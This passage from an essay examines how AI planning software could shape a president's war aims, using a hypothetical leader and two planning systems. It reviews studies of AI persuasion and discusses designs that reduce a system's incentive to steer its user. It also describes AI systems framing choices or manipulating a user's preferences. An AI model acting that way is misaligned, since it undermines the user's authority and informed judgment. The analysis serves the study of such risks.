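Neither experiment shows what would happen to a leader surrounded by advisers. The participants were members of the public who each faced one persuader alone and discussed policies they had no power to decide. A president hears rival arguments before and after each briefing and must answer for the result. The persuaders in both studies also argued for a position, whereas Anvil only drew up a list of options. An experiment closer to Sorel's situation would give officials the same crisis, vary the first list of options they see, and compare their stated war aims a month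 later.

Other research is relevant to parts of that gap. Biased chatbots often persuade people by changing how they frame a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025). The experiment described in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* used obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, because participants were unlikely to have strong views on them. Sorel may not have strong views either on how many months of rocket fire a friendly government is worth.

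People may also resist software less than they resist a general. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Some only gave advice, and the others decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won a lottery. Talking it over with an AI or another person did not change how much they gave. The fundraising AI may have succeeded where advice did not because it was instructed to win donations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has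 not appeared outside them.

It is also hard to tell from a conversation whether a system is learning a person's aims or preparing to change them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a small model that learned to persuade by trial and error. In about 80 percent of its conversations, it opened by asking about the other person's concerns, constraints or priorities. A planner trying to learn Sorel's aims would begin the same way.

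Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A menu of options that lacks a ceasefire fits neither description well, because it contains no lie but also gives Sorel no reason she could inspect and reject.

### Planning before the aim is settled

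A system that doesn't know Sorel's aim could keep several candidates and look for a plan that does reasonably well under all of them. Suppose it drafts a plan that combines rocket defences for the towns with aid to the ousted government, and the plan scores 0.4 for government and 0.6 for quiet. Anvil's Sorel would score this plan at 0.44 and Harbour's at 0.56, so both would prefer it to doing nothing. It falls at most 0.24 short of the best plan for either version of Sorel, compared with 0.34 for the offensive and 0.44 for the ceasefire.

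A mixed plan is sensible when the candidate aims are the right ones. But the software also supplies the list of candidates, and Anvil's might consist of three reasons to attack. Some wars also have no good mixed plan. Where there is one, approving it may itself lead Sorel to want a client state across the border.

The system could instead try to find out by showing her plans that the candidate aims would rank differently. Harbour and Anvil would both have learned more from offering the offensive beside the ceasefire in March. Amin and Singh's proof depends on questions of this kind, but it assumes that asking them does not change preferences. Kanwal and Tran call elicitation "an intervention in preference formation", and here the first answer would be enough to tip a president who is nearly indifferent between the plans. Her staff could reduce the damage by showing her the same pair a week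 later in the opposite order and recording "undecided" if her answer changed. That takes time, and a president may not have the patience for it, but it would at least keep a guess from being logged as a fact.

Reversible steps provide this kind of time. If Sorel begins with something she can undo, a mistaken guess about her aim does less harm, and she can learn how she feels about the result. Carroll and colleagues' proof concerns changes of mind that nobody can reverse, so keeping steps reversible also weakens an AI's incentive to exploit such changes. But wars make steps harder to undo than they look on paper. Option C in 1964 was designed so that Washington could slow down or stop, yet by July 1965 Ball was warning that heavy casualties would make stopping impossible without humiliation. Even when a step can be reversed on the ground, its effect on the leader's mind may not be reversible,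 because people who have invested in a course tend to persist with it. Waiting also carries a risk, since the rebels may withdraw their ceasefire offer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that people build preferences out of values and reasons, and that a reward function suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can readily trade one value against another. For broader tasks, they think a system should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant, they suggest, doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets the person's values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests.

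The same paper suggests how to build a system with less reason to steer its user. The system would rank the results of carrying out any given instruction, but it would not rank futures in which the user gave different instructions against each other. Anvil could then prefer a good attack to a bad one without preferring that Sorel attack. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale. The design also would not change what happened in the example, because Anvil never had a motive to steer Sorel and its first menu came from its training data.

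Standards for the role could require a planning system to include in its menu at least one plan for each serious aim, list the options it rejected, and state the odds in the same form for every option. Agreeing on these standards would be difficult. Officers and presidents already dispute whether objectives or options should come first, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such questions for society to settle. Somebody would also have to decide which aims are serious.

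The remaining proposal is to leave forming the aim to the leader and stop trying to predict it. Sorel would say what she wants, including which second-best results she could live with, and the software would plan for that and come back to her when events raised a question she hadn't answered. This respects her authority better than the alternatives do, and it fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people supply the judgment. But presidents have seldom stated their aims this fully, and Lindblom thought nobody could do so in the abstract. If Sorel's instruction is still "restore stability", the software has to either stop or interpret it, and McChrystal's staff showed in 2009 how far a literal reading can go.

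### Staffs have always done this

A defender of planning software can reply that human advisers shape leaders' aims too. Bundy's working group dropped the quiet deal between the Vietnamese before Johnson could consider it, and the military brought Obama one option framed as three. Officials also treated past approvals as evidence of what a president wanted, as when they used NSAM 288 to rule out withdrawal eight months after Johnson approved it. On this view, an AI planner that shapes Sorel's aims does what her generals would have done, and may offer her more options than they would.

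The reply is right about the mechanism. But Johnson's government also included Ball and Humphrey, who wrote to him opposing the war, though he disregarded them. Rival advisers work for different departments and have read different things, and a president can play them off against each other. If every department drafts with Anvil, their papers may differ on details but draw the same set of choices from Anvil. Tomaino's finding suggests that Sorel would also push back less against software than against a general whose ambitions she knows.

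Software has an advantage over a staff because officials can run it again. Nobody can ask Bundy's group to start over with neutralization on the list and see what it would have recommended by December. Sorel's aides could run the same system twice with the same intelligence, once with Anvil's opening menu and once with Harbour's, and compare the plans it drafts three rounds later. If the plans differ as much as the two wars in the example, Sorel should learn that before she approves the first plan.
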